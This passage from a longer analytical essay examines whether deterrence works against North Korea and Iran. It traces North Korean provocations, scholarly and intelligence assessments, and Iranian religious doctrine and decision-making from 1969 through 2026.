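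On 15 April 1969, Kim Il Sung's birthday, North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 men aboard. Richard Nixon considered bombing a North Korean airfield, but his advisers feared a wider war. He instead sent a naval task force and resumed the flights with fighter escorts.

The Ford administration took a firmer line in 1976. On 18 August North Korean soldiers used axes and clubs to kill two American officers supervising the trimming of a poplar tree in the Joint Security Area, a small part of the border zone where the two sides meet. Three days later American engineers went back and cut the tree down, with South Korean special forces beside them and bombers and fighters overhead. North Korean troops watched but did not interfere. Later that day Kim Il Sung sent a message calling the killings "regretful", without accepting blame.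 The United States first dismissed the message as inadequate, then accepted it.

In the 1980s North Korean agents turned to bombings abroad. On 9 October 1983 they tried to kill President Chun Doo-hwan with a bomb at a mausoleum in Rangoon, Burma. Chun was running late and survived, but the explosion killed 17 South Koreans, including four ministers, and four Burmese. Some of his generals wanted to bomb the North. Chun refused, and the Reagan administration urged him to hold back. On 29 November 1987 two agents left a bomb on Korean Air flight 858, killing all 115 people aboard. One of the agents survived a suicide attempt and confessed that the aim had been to disrupt the 1988 Seoul Olympics. The Games went ahead, and the United States put North Korea on its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

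On 26 March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. Investigators from South Korea and four other countries blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea still denies responsibility. South Korea cut off most trade with the North. On 23 November North Korean artillery fired about 170 shells at Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the disputed sea border, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korean marines fired back 80 shells. Robert Gates, then the American secretary of defense, later wrote that South Korea's first plans for retaliation were "disproportionately aggressive" and that he and Barack Obama spent days on the phone arguing for restraint. In December South Korea held another live-fire exercise on the island. The North had threatened a deadlier response, but it did nothing and said the exercise was not worth reacting to.

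On 4 August 2015, landmines maimed two South Korean soldiers. South Korea said the North had planted the mines, and it resumed loudspeaker propaganda broadcasts across the border. On 20 August the two sides exchanged fire without casualties. Kim Jong Un put his front-line troops on a war footing and demanded that the broadcasts stop. After more than forty hours of talks, the two sides reached a bargain in which North Korea expressed regret for the soldiers' injuries and South Korea switched the loudspeakers off.

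### What recurs

The most thorough argument that these attacks were calculated is *North Korea's Military-Diplomatic Campaigns, 1966-2008* (2011), by the Japanese security scholar Narushige Michishita. He argues that over four decades Pyongyang consistently used force as an extension of diplomacy to advance its strategic aims. In the 1960s, those aims included undermining South Korea. By the 1990s they had become more modest, and North Korea mainly wanted to survive, obtain economic aid and normalize relations with the United States and Japan.

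North Korean forces have usually chosen isolated targets, such as an intelligence ship, a reconnaissance plane or an airliner. They have also often attacked where the rules were in dispute. The American-led UN Command drew the sea border near Yeonpyeong in 1953 without North Korea's agreement, so Pyongyang can present an attack there as self-defence.

Most of the attacks were also small enough for the other side to absorb. North Korea did not mass its army behind them and usually stopped after the first blow. The attempts to kill Park and Chun were exceptions. Park survived only because of a police checkpoint, and Chun only because his motorcade was late. Had either man died, his successor would have been under tremendous pressure to retaliate. Whoever ordered these attacks may have weighed the odds carefully, but he was still willing to risk a war. In 1972 Kim Il Sung told a South Korean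 envoy that extremists had carried out the Blue House raid without his approval. He had purged several generals by then, so this may have been true, or he may have been looking for someone to blame.

CSIS's *DPRK Provocations Possible Around South Korean Elections* found that over six decades the largest increases in provocations came in 1966–69, when the United States was fighting in Vietnam, and in 2012–17, during Kim Jong Un's early years in power. It also found that North Korea did not necessarily treat liberal and conservative South Korean presidents differently when it acted around elections.

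A threat made near an election can work without changing the military balance. *Coercive Diplomacy for Political Objective* (Watanabe 2023), a study from Japan's defence ministry research institute, argues that coercion directly targets civilian leaders, who may fear losing ground to domestic rivals more than damage to the country. For example, a president who has promised voters better relations with the North has much to lose from a crisis, even if it causes no deaths.

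Lebow and Stein's complaint about deterrence theory also applies to Michishita's argument, because a historian who looks for a purpose behind an attack can nearly always find one. Better evidence for calculation comes from the occasions when the other side made attacking more dangerous. In August 1976 and December 2010, North Korea held back while a prepared opponent did exactly what it had objected to. But there are only two such cases, and North Korea may not have planned to do anything more in either.

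Michishita's conclusion also concerns the North's purposes more than its success. The bombing of flight 858 did not stop the Olympics, and the shelling of Yeonpyeong led South Korea to strengthen the island's defences and give local commanders more freedom to return fire. But the crisis that began in 1993, when Pyongyang announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, led to the 1994 agreement, in which the United States promised fuel oil and two reactors in exchange for a freeze of the North's nuclear programme.

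### Kang, Cha and the danger of decline

In their 2003 book *Nuclear North Korea*, the political scientists David Kang and Victor Cha debated whether North Korea would continue to avoid a major war. Kang argued that it had been deterred since 1953 because its rulers knew it would lose. Scholars and officials had nevertheless predicted a North Korean attack for fifty years, often by borrowing theories about strong states that fight before a rising rival overtakes them. Kang thought these theories did not fit because the North had never been strong enough to challenge the alliance of South Korea and the United States, and had soon fallen further behind. He saw little reason to expect an attack as its chances got worse, since it had not attacked when they were better.

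Cha agreed that another invasion like that of 1950 was unlikely, but he worried that a regime that could no longer bear its situation might launch a smaller attack. Using prospect theory, he argued that a ruler who sees himself slowly losing everything may gamble on violence to disrupt the status quo and force others to bargain. The leader in the earlier worked example, whose position has fallen from 60 to 20, is such a ruler.

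The 1990s were the best test of Cha's fear. North Korea lost its Soviet patron in 1991, Kim Il Sung died in 1994, and a famine then killed at least several hundred thousand people. South Korea, by contrast, had become rich. North Korea sent commandos south by submarine in 1996 and apologised after the submarine ran aground, but it did not gamble on a larger attack, which favours Kang's view. Cha's supporters can reply that Chinese help, foreign food aid and the 1994 agreement kept the regime's position from becoming unbearable, and no one can know what it would have done without them.

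Kang and Cha disagreed less about policy than about theory. Kang favoured engagement because he thought North Korea was weak, frightened and already deterred. Cha favoured a wary form that he called "hawk engagement". He argued that aid and trade would give the regime something to lose, and that if it misbehaved anyway, the United States would find it easier to persuade its allies to punish it. Both views count against putting so much pressure on North Korea that it has nothing left to protect.

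### The argument of 2017

In July 2017 North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile. On 8 August President Trump said further threats would meet with "fire and fury", and two days later North Korean state media described a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American territory with a large air base.

On 13 August H. R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser, was asked on ABC News whether the United States could tolerate a nuclear-armed North Korea as it had tolerated the Soviet arsenal. He asked in reply how classical deterrence theory could apply to a regime that practised "unspeakable brutality against its own people", threatened its neighbours and might now threaten the United States directly. The White House had reasoned similarly in 2002, and Mao's record with the bomb is evidence against both arguments.

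Two days after McMaster spoke, state media reported that Kim Jong Un had reviewed the Guam plan and would watch American behaviour a little longer before deciding. He never carried it out, but he fired missiles over Japan, and on 3 September North Korea conducted its sixth and largest nuclear test, of what it said was a hydrogen bomb. After testing a larger intercontinental missile on 29 November, Kim declared his nuclear force complete. He then sent athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea and met Trump in Singapore in June 2018. Kim avoided firing missiles close to an American base but continued the tests that gave him a way to strike American cities.

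In October 2017 Yong Suk Lee, a senior official in the CIA's Korea Mission Center, told a public conference in Washington that Kim was a rational actor with a clear purpose. Lee thought Kim was unlikely to wake up one morning and decide to attack Los Angeles, because Kim wanted to "rule for a long time and die peacefully in his own bed". Lee based his judgment on what Kim wanted for himself, whereas McMaster based his on how Kim treated his subjects.

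Neither man fully addressed the possibility that Kim would misread the United States or grow bolder. Jervis and Rapp Hooper warned the following spring, in *Perception and Misperception on the Korean Peninsula*, that American threats and promises would work only if Pyongyang understood them as Washington intended, and that a miscalculation would have uniquely grave consequences. Kim could not easily tell, for instance, whether "fire and fury" was bluster or a sign of a coming attack. The Pentagon also wrote, in a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD: North Korea is Committed to its Nuclear Forces* (2018), that nuclear weapons might in time "further increase Kim Jong Un's tolerance for risk".

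Some officials were considering a limited strike to make Kim take American threats seriously. Cha, whom the White House had considered for ambassador to Seoul, published an objection in January 2018. He argued that if Kim could not be deterred without a strike, there was no reason to expect a strike to deter him from retaliating.

### The 2023 intelligence estimate

American intelligence agencies made their most careful public forecast in the National Intelligence Council's *North Korea* (2023), an estimate completed that January and declassified in June. According to the Atlantic Council, it was the first such estimate on North Korea that the agencies had published in more than a decade. *North Korea* considers three ways Kim might use his growing arsenal between 2023 and 2030.

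The National Intelligence Council judged that Kim would most likely pursue coercion, using threats and perhaps limited force to intimidate his neighbours and win concessions, while trying not to provoke a response that would endanger his rule. It noted that he had relied largely on non-lethal coercion until then. But it expected him to consider riskier actions as his arsenal improved, possibly including lethal attacks with conventional weapons, because he would trust his nuclear weapons to prevent an unacceptably strong reply.

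The agencies thought it much less likely that Kim would adopt an offensive strategy, using force, perhaps including nuclear weapons, to seize territory and dominate the peninsula. This would become more likely if he believed he could overpower South Korea's army while keeping the United States out and China on his side, or if a crisis convinced him he had one last chance. The first condition resembles what Kim Il Sung and Stalin believed in 1950, and the second is close to Cha's fear.

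They also thought it very unlikely that Kim would keep the weapons purely for defence and give up coercion. They considered nuclear use unlikely unless Kim believed both that his regime was in peril and that conventional or chemical weapons could not achieve his aims.

The estimate gives some support to each side of the wider dispute. The agencies judged that Kim wants to survive and limits his risks accordingly, but that nuclear weapons may lead him to take more of them. CSIS's *North Korea* puts more weight on his ambition, arguing that he wants strong nuclear and conventional forces so that he can coerce and dominate South Korea, and potentially change the balance of power on the peninsula through larger attacks. The forecasts differ mainly on how far Kim would go if he thought he could avoid serious consequences. His restraint so far doesn't show which forecast is right, because he has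 faced American and South Korean forces throughout his rule.

### The nuclear laws

North Korea's laws describe its nuclear weapons as a means of preventing defeat, but allow it to use them very early. A 2013 law said the weapons were for deterring and repelling an attack and for retaliation. The legislature replaced it in September 2022. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) finds that the central ideas did not change, but that the conditions for use can be read very broadly. Under the new law, North Korea may use nuclear weapons if it judges a "fatal military attack" on important strategic targets to be "on the horizon", or if it needs them to take the initiative in a war.

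CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* describes North Korea's 2022 nuclear law as a marked departure from its 2013 law. In the earlier law, North Korea promised not to use nuclear weapons against a country without them unless that country joined a nuclear power in attacking it. CSIS reads the 2022 law as a sign that Pyongyang intends to strike first, against South Korea and the American forces there, if it expects an attack on its leaders or main military sites.

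One clause gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons but requires that, if an attack endangers his command, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. South Korea and the United States had rehearsed attacks designed to kill the North's leaders, and North Korea was warning them that killing Kim would not save them. Schelling described this tactic of giving up one's own freedom to retreat.

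A ruler writes such a law only if he expects it to deter his enemies and wants to stay alive. But the law could make a crisis much more dangerous. South Korea has plans to destroy North Korean missiles before they are launched, and North Korea now threatens to launch them before they can be destroyed, so each side has a reason to hurry if it thinks the other is about to act. A false report of an attack on Kim, or a failure of his communications, could start a war he did not want.

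Article 89 of North Korea's new constitution says that Kim *may* delegate the authority to launch nuclear weapons to his nuclear command, according to *Quick Take* (2026) from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea. 38 North thinks this probably restates arrangements that had existed for years. In May 2026 The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* reported, more dramatically, that the constitution now required a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim, but the automatic-strike clause dates from 2022.

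### Confidence and caution in 2025 and 2026

North Korea is now much better armed than it was in 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) cites outside experts who think the country may have assembled about 50 warheads and has produced enough fissile material for up to 90. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and could have 50 by 2035. North Korea reportedly tested ballistic missiles in eight of the first ten months of 2026, though it has not tested a nuclear device since 2017.

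North Korea is also less poor than it was. In 2024 it sent more than 11,000 troops to help Russia fight Ukraine, along with shells and missiles. ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates American intelligence, reported in March that payments from Russia, renewed trade and stolen cryptocurrency had raised the regime's foreign income to its highest level since before 2018. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told Congress that the cryptocurrency thefts had probably brought in $2 billion in 2025, and called the regime "increasingly confident". The regime is therefore further from the slow ruin that worried Cha than it was in the 1990s, and overconfidence has become a more immediate danger.

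ODNI nevertheless concluded that North Korea "is likely to remain deterred by U.S. and allied forces". In the same assessment, it warned that Pyongyang had shown it was willing to attack South Korea and the United States by unconventional means, and that it might use chemical weapons in a clandestine attack. These judgements are consistent because a state deterred from war may still carry out attacks small or deniable enough to escape a full response.

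North Korea took a tougher position towards the South at a party congress in February 2026 and afterwards, according to 38 North's *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (2026). Its new constitution treats the Koreas as two separate states and drops the goal of reunification. Kim Jong Un may have given up hope of absorbing the South, or he may want to make it easier to threaten nuclear war against people he no longer calls compatriots. In June, according to The Express Tribune's *North Korea's Kim says country will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026), he said that North Korea would "exercise" its position as a nuclear state, which did not require attacking anyone. In July, according to CSIS, he watched a new destroyer test a cruise missile and naval guns.

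The American and Israeli attacks on Iran gave Kim another argument for keeping nuclear weapons. *North Korea's Kim Jong Un doubles down on nuclear program* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on 23 March 2026, three weeks into the war, he told North Korea's parliament that the country would consolidate its status as a nuclear power and treat South Korea as its "most hostile" enemy. He accused the United States of "state-sponsored terrorism and aggression". According to CNN's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea's decision*, he did not name Iran, but said that "the present situation clearly proves" that North Korea had been right to reject American pressure and "sweet talk". North Korea had made a similar argument after 2011, when NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear programme in 2003.

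The speech served Kim's interests, since he had decided to keep his weapons long before the war. But the lesson is reasonable for a ruler who wants to survive, and it makes disarmament harder to negotiate. He would have to trust the United States to leave him alone once he gave up the weapons, and he has now watched it attack a country that had none. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* predicts that pressuring him to disarm will be futile.

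The United States promises to end the Kim regime if it ever uses a nuclear weapon, but *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) suggests that the war may lead Kim to conclude that his regime could survive. On the first day, American forces hit roughly 1,000 Iranian targets and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. They had unusually good intelligence on where Iran's leaders were and killed many senior figures, but the government survived. Bennett doubts that American intelligence on North Korea's leaders will ever be as good.

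That would weaken deterrence if Kim cared only about whether some North Korean government survived the war. But the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Kim presumably very much wants to avoid the same fate. The attack on Iran was also conventional, whereas a North Korean nuclear attack could bring a nuclear reply, which far less of his government would probably survive.

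## Whether religious belief overrides survival in Iran's decisions

Some of Iran's enemies doubt that its rulers want to stay alive, whereas most people who fear Kim Jong Un accept that he does. On 15 February 2026, two weeks before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the men he was negotiating with "radical Shiite clerics" who made geopolitical decisions "on the basis of pure theology" (Iran International, *‘We are dealing with radical Shiite clerics’ in Iran talks, Rubio says*, 2026). After the war began, he said in a White House video that a country run by clerics with "an apocalyptic vision of the future" must never have nuclear weapons (Washington Examiner, *White House deploys Marco Rubio to clarify messaging about Iran conflict*).

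Rubio's explanation of the war's timing suggests an opponent concerned with survival rather than an apocalypse. He said Iran was building a "conventional shield" of so many missiles and drones that nobody would dare to attack its nuclear programme. A government that builds such a shield wants to deter its enemies and protect what it has. He also said that destroying the shield would force Iran to "deal with the world seriously", which assumes that its rulers respond to pressure. Rubio could answer that believers in an apocalypse might behave sensibly until they had a bomb. But then outsiders could learn very little from their record before they got one, and the case that they can't be deterred would depend on what they believe.

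### Lewis and the "inducement"

The best-known statement of the apocalyptic reading comes from the Princeton historian Bernard Lewis, in *On the chances "MAD" would deter Iran from using nukes*, an extract from his August 2006 article for the Wall Street Journal. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even if the other struck first. Lewis thought two things might deter Iran from a nuclear attack on Israel, the deaths of Palestinians in the attack and Israeli retaliation. He doubted that Palestinian deaths would trouble Iran's leaders, and he thought a "suicide or martyrdom complex" in parts of the Islamic world had already weakened the deterrent effect of retaliation. He wrote that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and his followers "clearly believe" that the final struggle between good and evil has begun. In this view, believers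 who died in the struggle would go to heaven. Lewis concluded that for people who think this way, mutual destruction is "not a constraint; it is an inducement". His former student Martin Kramer quotes this line in *What Bernard Lewis saw in Iran*.

Lewis was describing a ruler who meets the strict definition of undeterrable. In the earlier worked example, the status quo is worth 60 and a successful attack 100. A ruler who valued his own martyrdom at 80 would attack whatever the odds of retaliation, because even martyrdom would be better than the status quo. Retaliation would be an inducement to attack only if he valued martyrdom above 100, and so preferred it to a successful attack.

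Such a ruler would hardly need to wait for a nuclear weapon, since Iran could have provoked a ruinous war with the United States at almost any time since the 1979 revolution. The American Conservative's *Iran Still Isn’t a Martyr-State* argues similarly that a regime willing to invite its own destruction would attack its stronger enemies directly. A supporter of Lewis might reply that Iran's rulers are waiting because only a bomb would let them destroy Israel as they died. That is possible, but they would then be patient and care whether their attack succeeded, so missile defences might deter them even if retaliation would not.

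Lewis also noted that Ahmadinejad had promised to answer an international offer on the nuclear programme by 22 August, which in 2006 fell on the anniversary of Muhammad's night journey to heaven. Lewis thought it "far from certain" that Iran was planning a cataclysm for that day, but advised readers to bear the possibility in mind. Boing Boing's *World still here* (2006) pointed out that when the day came, Iran offered to resume negotiations. A more mundane explanation for the date is that 22 August was the last day of the Iranian month of Mordad. The episode does not refute Lewis's general argument, but it shows how easily an outsider can find religious meaning in an ordinary deadline.

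Benjamin Netanyahu took up the argument in 2009, as he became Israel's prime minister for the second time. In an interview with The Atlantic, he called Iran's government a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and said the world should worry if "the wide-eyed believer" got hold of weapons of mass death, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. At the United Nations in 2012, he quoted Lewis and added that Iran's leaders expected a medieval holy man to reappear after a devastating holy war. But in the same speech he asked the world to set a red line for Iran's uranium enrichment and predicted that Iran would back down. Both positions can be right only if threats could deter Iran's rulers before they had a bomb but not afterward.

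Lewis did not think his argument required a war. He opposed an invasion, and when an interviewer asked him about military action in 2012, he answered, "I don't think it's the right answer." Kramer notes that Lewis never ruled out force as a last resort but feared that an attack would lead Iranian patriots to support the regime.

### The Hidden Imam

The holy man in Netanyahu's speech is the twelfth imam. Most Iranians belong to the Twelver branch of Shia Islam, which holds that the rightful leaders of the Muslims after Muhammad were twelve men of his family, the imams. Twelvers believe that the last of them, born in 868, went into hiding as a child, communicated through deputies until 941, and is still alive in hiding. They believe God will send him back before the end of time as the Mahdi, a saviour who will set up a just government over the whole world.

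Some traditions about the Mahdi's return are very violent. *Apocalyptic Politics* (Khalaji 2008), a study of whether Iranian policy is rational, cites one in which his sword kills a third of humanity and plague kills another third. Mehdi Khalaji trained for fourteen years in the seminaries of Qom, the centre of Iran's clergy, before moving to a Washington research institute. He is hostile to the Iranian government, so his findings are more credible where they are reassuring.

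Belief in the imam's return is ordinary Shia doctrine, and a person can hold it for a lifetime without acting on it, as many Christians do with the Second Coming. It matters for deterrence mainly if believers think they can bring the return closer by starting a war. According to Khalaji, the traditional texts say that prayer and obedience are the only human acts that can hasten it. They forbid believers to predict its date and tell them to reject anyone who claims to be in contact with the imam. In the traditional view, even setting up a religious government before his return was wrong, because only he had the right to rule.

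Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the 1979 revolution, rejected that last point. He argued that believers should not wait, and that a senior religious scholar could govern in the imam's name until he returned. This theory is the basis for the office of Supreme Leader. It also gives the ruling clerics a reason not to hasten the imam's return, since they govern on his behalf and his return would end their rule. Khalaji found apocalyptic belief marginal among the clergy and strongest among laymen with little religious training.

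Ahmadinejad was such a layman. He opened his speeches with a prayer for the Mahdi's quick return, and said that the Hidden Imam was directing Iran's nuclear programme and had guided his 2007 speech at Columbia University. Some of his supporters thought, against the traditional view, that political action could speed the return. Certain traditions place the return in a time of chaos, and Khalaji worried that Ahmadinejad sometimes seemed to encourage chaos. But the only steps towards the return that Khalaji found in his speeches were applying Islamic law and inviting other leaders to accept Islam. Khalaji saw no clear sign of a secret plan, and thought Ahmadinejad's many rivals would have exposed one. He also reported that the president apparently belonged to a secret apocalyptic society, but his evidence was mostly rumour and interviews with anonymous clerics.

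The Supreme Leader, not the president, commands Iran's armed forces, and from 1989 until his death in 2026 that was Ali Khamenei. Khalaji found no speech in which Khamenei seemed especially eager for the imam's return, and judged that he would put the regime's vital interests above his ambitions. But Hudson Institute's *Iran's Aggression and the Shi'ite Apocalypse* quotes an Iranian scholar who counted Khamenei, with Ahmadinejad, among the "most lunatic and apocalyptic" figures in the government. Khalaji also reports that Khamenei sometimes settled difficult questions by opening the Quran at random and reading guidance into the page. A leader who does this may want very much to live and still misjudge his risks, so the habit is better evidence for the middle position than for Lewis's.

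Khalaji was more worried about the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that protects the regime. He wrote that apocalyptic belief had a strong following there, though he could not say how many members held it or in what form. He also thought Ahmadinejad's circle had links to the part of the Guard that oversaw the nuclear programme. If Iran built a bomb, the Guard would probably have custody of it. A reassuring judgement about Khamenei is therefore weak evidence of what a Guard commander might do in a crisis, or of what to expect from the men who have governed since Khamenei died.

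### The volunteers and the "martyr state"

The idea that Iran as a whole is willing to die comes largely from its war with Iraq. Tabatabai traces it to that war in *How Does Religion Really Influence Iranian Nuclear Policy*, but she rejects the conclusion that martyrdom governs decisions in Tehran. After Saddam invaded in 1980, Iran sent waves of lightly armed volunteers, many of them teenagers, against Iraqi trenches and across minefields, promising them paradise if they died. The sociologist Farhad Khosrokhavar coined the word "martyropathy" for this desire for death, and writers first applied it to Iran in that war, according to *Martyropathy in the Sunni and Shiite Worlds* (2019).

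Many of the volunteers in Iran's human-wave attacks on Iraqi forces were truly willing to die, but the men who sent them were sacrificing other people's lives. The attacks also had a military purpose. Iran had purged its officers after the revolution and could not get spare parts for its American weapons, but it had many more people than Iraq. By the summer of 1982, the attacks had helped drive the Iraqis out of most of the land they had taken.

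Khomeini's decision to invade Iraq in 1982 is stronger evidence that ideology could overrule prudence. He could probably have had peace that year on good terms, but he wanted to bring down Saddam, and the war went on for six more years. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the war, and Iran gained almost nothing from the years after 1982. This shows a very high tolerance for losses, though the regime's own survival was not in serious danger for most of that time.

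Michael Oren, Israel's ambassador to Washington, said some Israeli experts believed that Iran's leaders might accept the deaths of half of all Iranians in order to destroy Israel. The security analyst Andrew Grotto examined this and similar claims in *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009). Because the claim was so unusual and its supporters so sure of it, he expected to find "an avalanche of credible evidence", but he found only a few references, repeated over and over. According to The American Conservative's account of his findings, the claim rested on a few newspaper opinion pieces and a report from an Israeli think tank, which writers kept citing until the claim passed for common knowledge. Grotto added that no government on record had deliberately followed a policy that it knew would directly cause its own destruction.

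Grotto examined the literature rather than the beliefs of Iran's leaders. Its poor sourcing shows that the people who call Iran a martyr state have not made their case, but someone might still make a better one. His historical point is strong against Lewis, but it covers only governments that knew their actions would destroy them. Others, including Saddam's, have destroyed themselves without meaning to.

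### Khomeini's choices in 1988

In January 1988 Khomeini publicly corrected Khamenei, then president, who had said in a sermon that the government had to act within Islamic law. In a letter quoted by Khalaji, he wrote that the state could cancel its religious contracts with the people when the interests of the country and Islam required it, and could temporarily stop even the pilgrimage to Mecca, a basic duty of Muslims. He called safeguarding the regime "a religious duty above all duties". Soon afterwards he set up the Expediency Council, which can put the interests of the state ahead of religious objections to a law.

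The quarrel behind the letter was about domestic legislation, but the ruling applied to anything the government did. It makes the survival of the Islamic Republic a religious goal, so a devout leader need not choose between faith and self-preservation. Khamenei and his diplomats often said that Islam forbids nuclear weapons because they kill innocent people, but Khomeini's ruling would let a Supreme Leader set that prohibition aside whenever he thought the regime needed a bomb. Khalaji, who reviewed what Shia jurists have written about killing civilians in war, doubted that religion was much of a barrier even without the ruling.

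The ruling was soon tested when an Iranian mine nearly sank an American frigate in the Persian Gulf on 14 April 1988. Four days later the US Navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms, sank a frigate and a missile boat, and crippled another frigate. Iranian crews fought back that day. Iran then avoided another major battle with the Americans, although its speedboats continued to harass shipping. On 3 July, during a clash with some of those boats, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran took its complaint to the United Nations and later to the International Court of Justice.

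On 18 July Iran accepted a ceasefire that the Security Council had demanded a year earlier. Khomeini compared the decision to drinking poison. In a letter that former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani made public in 2006, Khomeini explained that the commander of the Revolutionary Guard saw no prospect of victory for five years, and that winning after that would take thousands more tanks and guns, hundreds of aircraft and even atomic weapons. The commander still wanted to fight, which Khomeini dismissed as sloganeering.

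It is hard to say how much the American attack contributed to the ceasefire, because Iraq was also winning on land and had been hitting Tehran with missiles. But the ceasefire is very hard to reconcile with the apocalyptic reading. Khomeini had told Iranians that God promised them victory, and Khalaji describes how deeply the retreat depressed the generation that had fought. If religious conviction were ever going to override calculation in Iran, it should have done so then, under the revolution's founder, in a war he considered holy. It is still worrying that Khomeini took six years to accept that he could not overthrow Saddam, when Saddam accepted after a month of bombing in 1991 that he had to leave Kuwait.

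### The halt of 2003 and the deal of 2015

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and another nuclear plant at Arak. The following spring American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq, with the stated aim of eliminating weapons of mass destruction. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and cooperate with inspectors.

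In the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), a December estimate, American intelligence agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They thought it had done so mainly because of international pressure, and inferred that Iran's decisions followed "a cost-benefit approach rather than a rush to a weapon" whatever the political, economic and military costs.

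*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013), a study written for the CIA, describes how the agencies reached that judgment. The draft of June 2007 still repeated their 2005 view that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Then new intelligence arrived, and the analysts, who had been badly wrong about Iraq, stopped to check it. Their new opening sentence caused an uproar, and Bush called it "eye-popping" because Iran was still enriching uranium and testing missiles. The agencies used "nuclear weapons program" to mean the design of a weapon and secret uranium work. A footnote excluded the declared enrichment plants, which were the focus of Bush's sanctions campaign. The agencies also judged, with slightly less confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of a bomb. Treverton found that intelligence officials repeated the main findings many times up to early 2012, and that later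 information tended to confirm them.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* attacked the inference about costs and benefits as policymaking disguised as intelligence. The complaint has some force, since one decision is limited evidence for a general claim about how a government thinks. International inspectors also reported in 2015 that Iran had continued some weapons-related studies after 2003, though in a less organised way, and Iranian documents that Israel stole in 2018 suggest that officials meant to continue parts of the work in secret. But a government that fears the consequences of discovery also hides a programme and breaks it into pieces. The estimate's conclusion about motive therefore still holds, even if "halted" slightly overstated what Iran had done.

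A similar disagreement surrounds the nuclear agreement of July 2015. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and sent some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in return for relief from sanctions that had badly damaged its economy. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. After Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent typically used in weapons.

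Opponents of the nuclear agreement argued that Iran had conceded little, because the main restrictions would expire within ten to fifteen years and it could spend the money it gained on its allies abroad. Khalaji warned after the deal that hardliners still controlled the army, the courts and regional policy, and that opposition to the West had become more important to the regime's identity than Islamic ideology. These are reasons to distrust Iran, but they describe a government that bargains and waits. A government that weighs consequences may also decide one day that a bomb is worth the risk, and Iranians have openly debated whether it is since the recent attacks on their country.

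### The missiles of January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike outside Baghdad airport killed Qassem Soleimani, the Guard general who ran Iran's network of foreign allies. Khamenei promised "severe revenge". Five days later Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, but it warned the Iraqi government shortly beforehand. The Americans, who also had their own intelligence, moved or sheltered many of their people and aircraft, and the missiles killed nobody. Iran's foreign minister said Iran had concluded its response and did not want war, and Trump did not strike back.

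The attack was the first time Iran had openly fired ballistic missiles at American forces, so it was not timid. But the warning makes sense only if Iran's leaders wanted to satisfy their supporters without giving the United States a reason to hit back harder.

Iran's leaders were trying to limit the fighting, but they came closer to war than they probably intended. The explosions gave more than a hundred American soldiers brain injuries, and a hit on a crowded shelter could have forced Trump to retaliate. Hours after the launch, a Guard air-defence crew near Tehran, expecting an American counterattack, mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an American missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. *An Iranian Worldview*, an essay on the country's strategic culture, argues that pride in Iran's ancient civilisation encourages long-term thinking but can also breed overconfidence, which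 is another reason a plan to limit fighting might fail.

### Proxies and plots abroad

Iran has fought the United States and Israel mostly through other groups. The Revolutionary Guard helped create Hezbollah in Lebanon in the early 1980s, and suicide bombers with links to Iran killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in October 1983. Iran later armed the Houthi movement in Yemen and militias in Iraq that attacked American troops. People who consider Iran fanatical cite this four-decade record as proof.

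The American Conservative draws the opposite conclusion, that weak states use proxies because they do not want to risk an open fight. Iran has often been right to expect that proxies would let it avoid one. Ronald Reagan withdrew the marines from Lebanon within months of the 1983 Beirut barracks bombing and did not attack Iran. The people who die carrying out proxy attacks are also mostly Lebanese, Iraqis or Yemenis, so Iran's use of proxies is poor evidence that its rulers are ready to become martyrs themselves.

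The murder plots are harder to explain as caution. In 1992 gunmen killed four Iranian Kurdish dissidents at the Mykonos restaurant in Berlin. When a German court found in 1997 that Iran's top leaders had ordered the killings, European governments withdrew their ambassadors. Iranian assassinations in Europe then became rare for some years, which suggests that even a modest penalty deterred Iran. But in 2011 an Iranian-American car salesman, acting for members of the Guard, tried to hire a Mexican drug gang to blow up the Saudi ambassador in a Washington restaurant. The man he took for a gang member was an American government informant. Iran would have gained little from the ambassador's death, and a bomb that killed diners in the American capital could have started a war.

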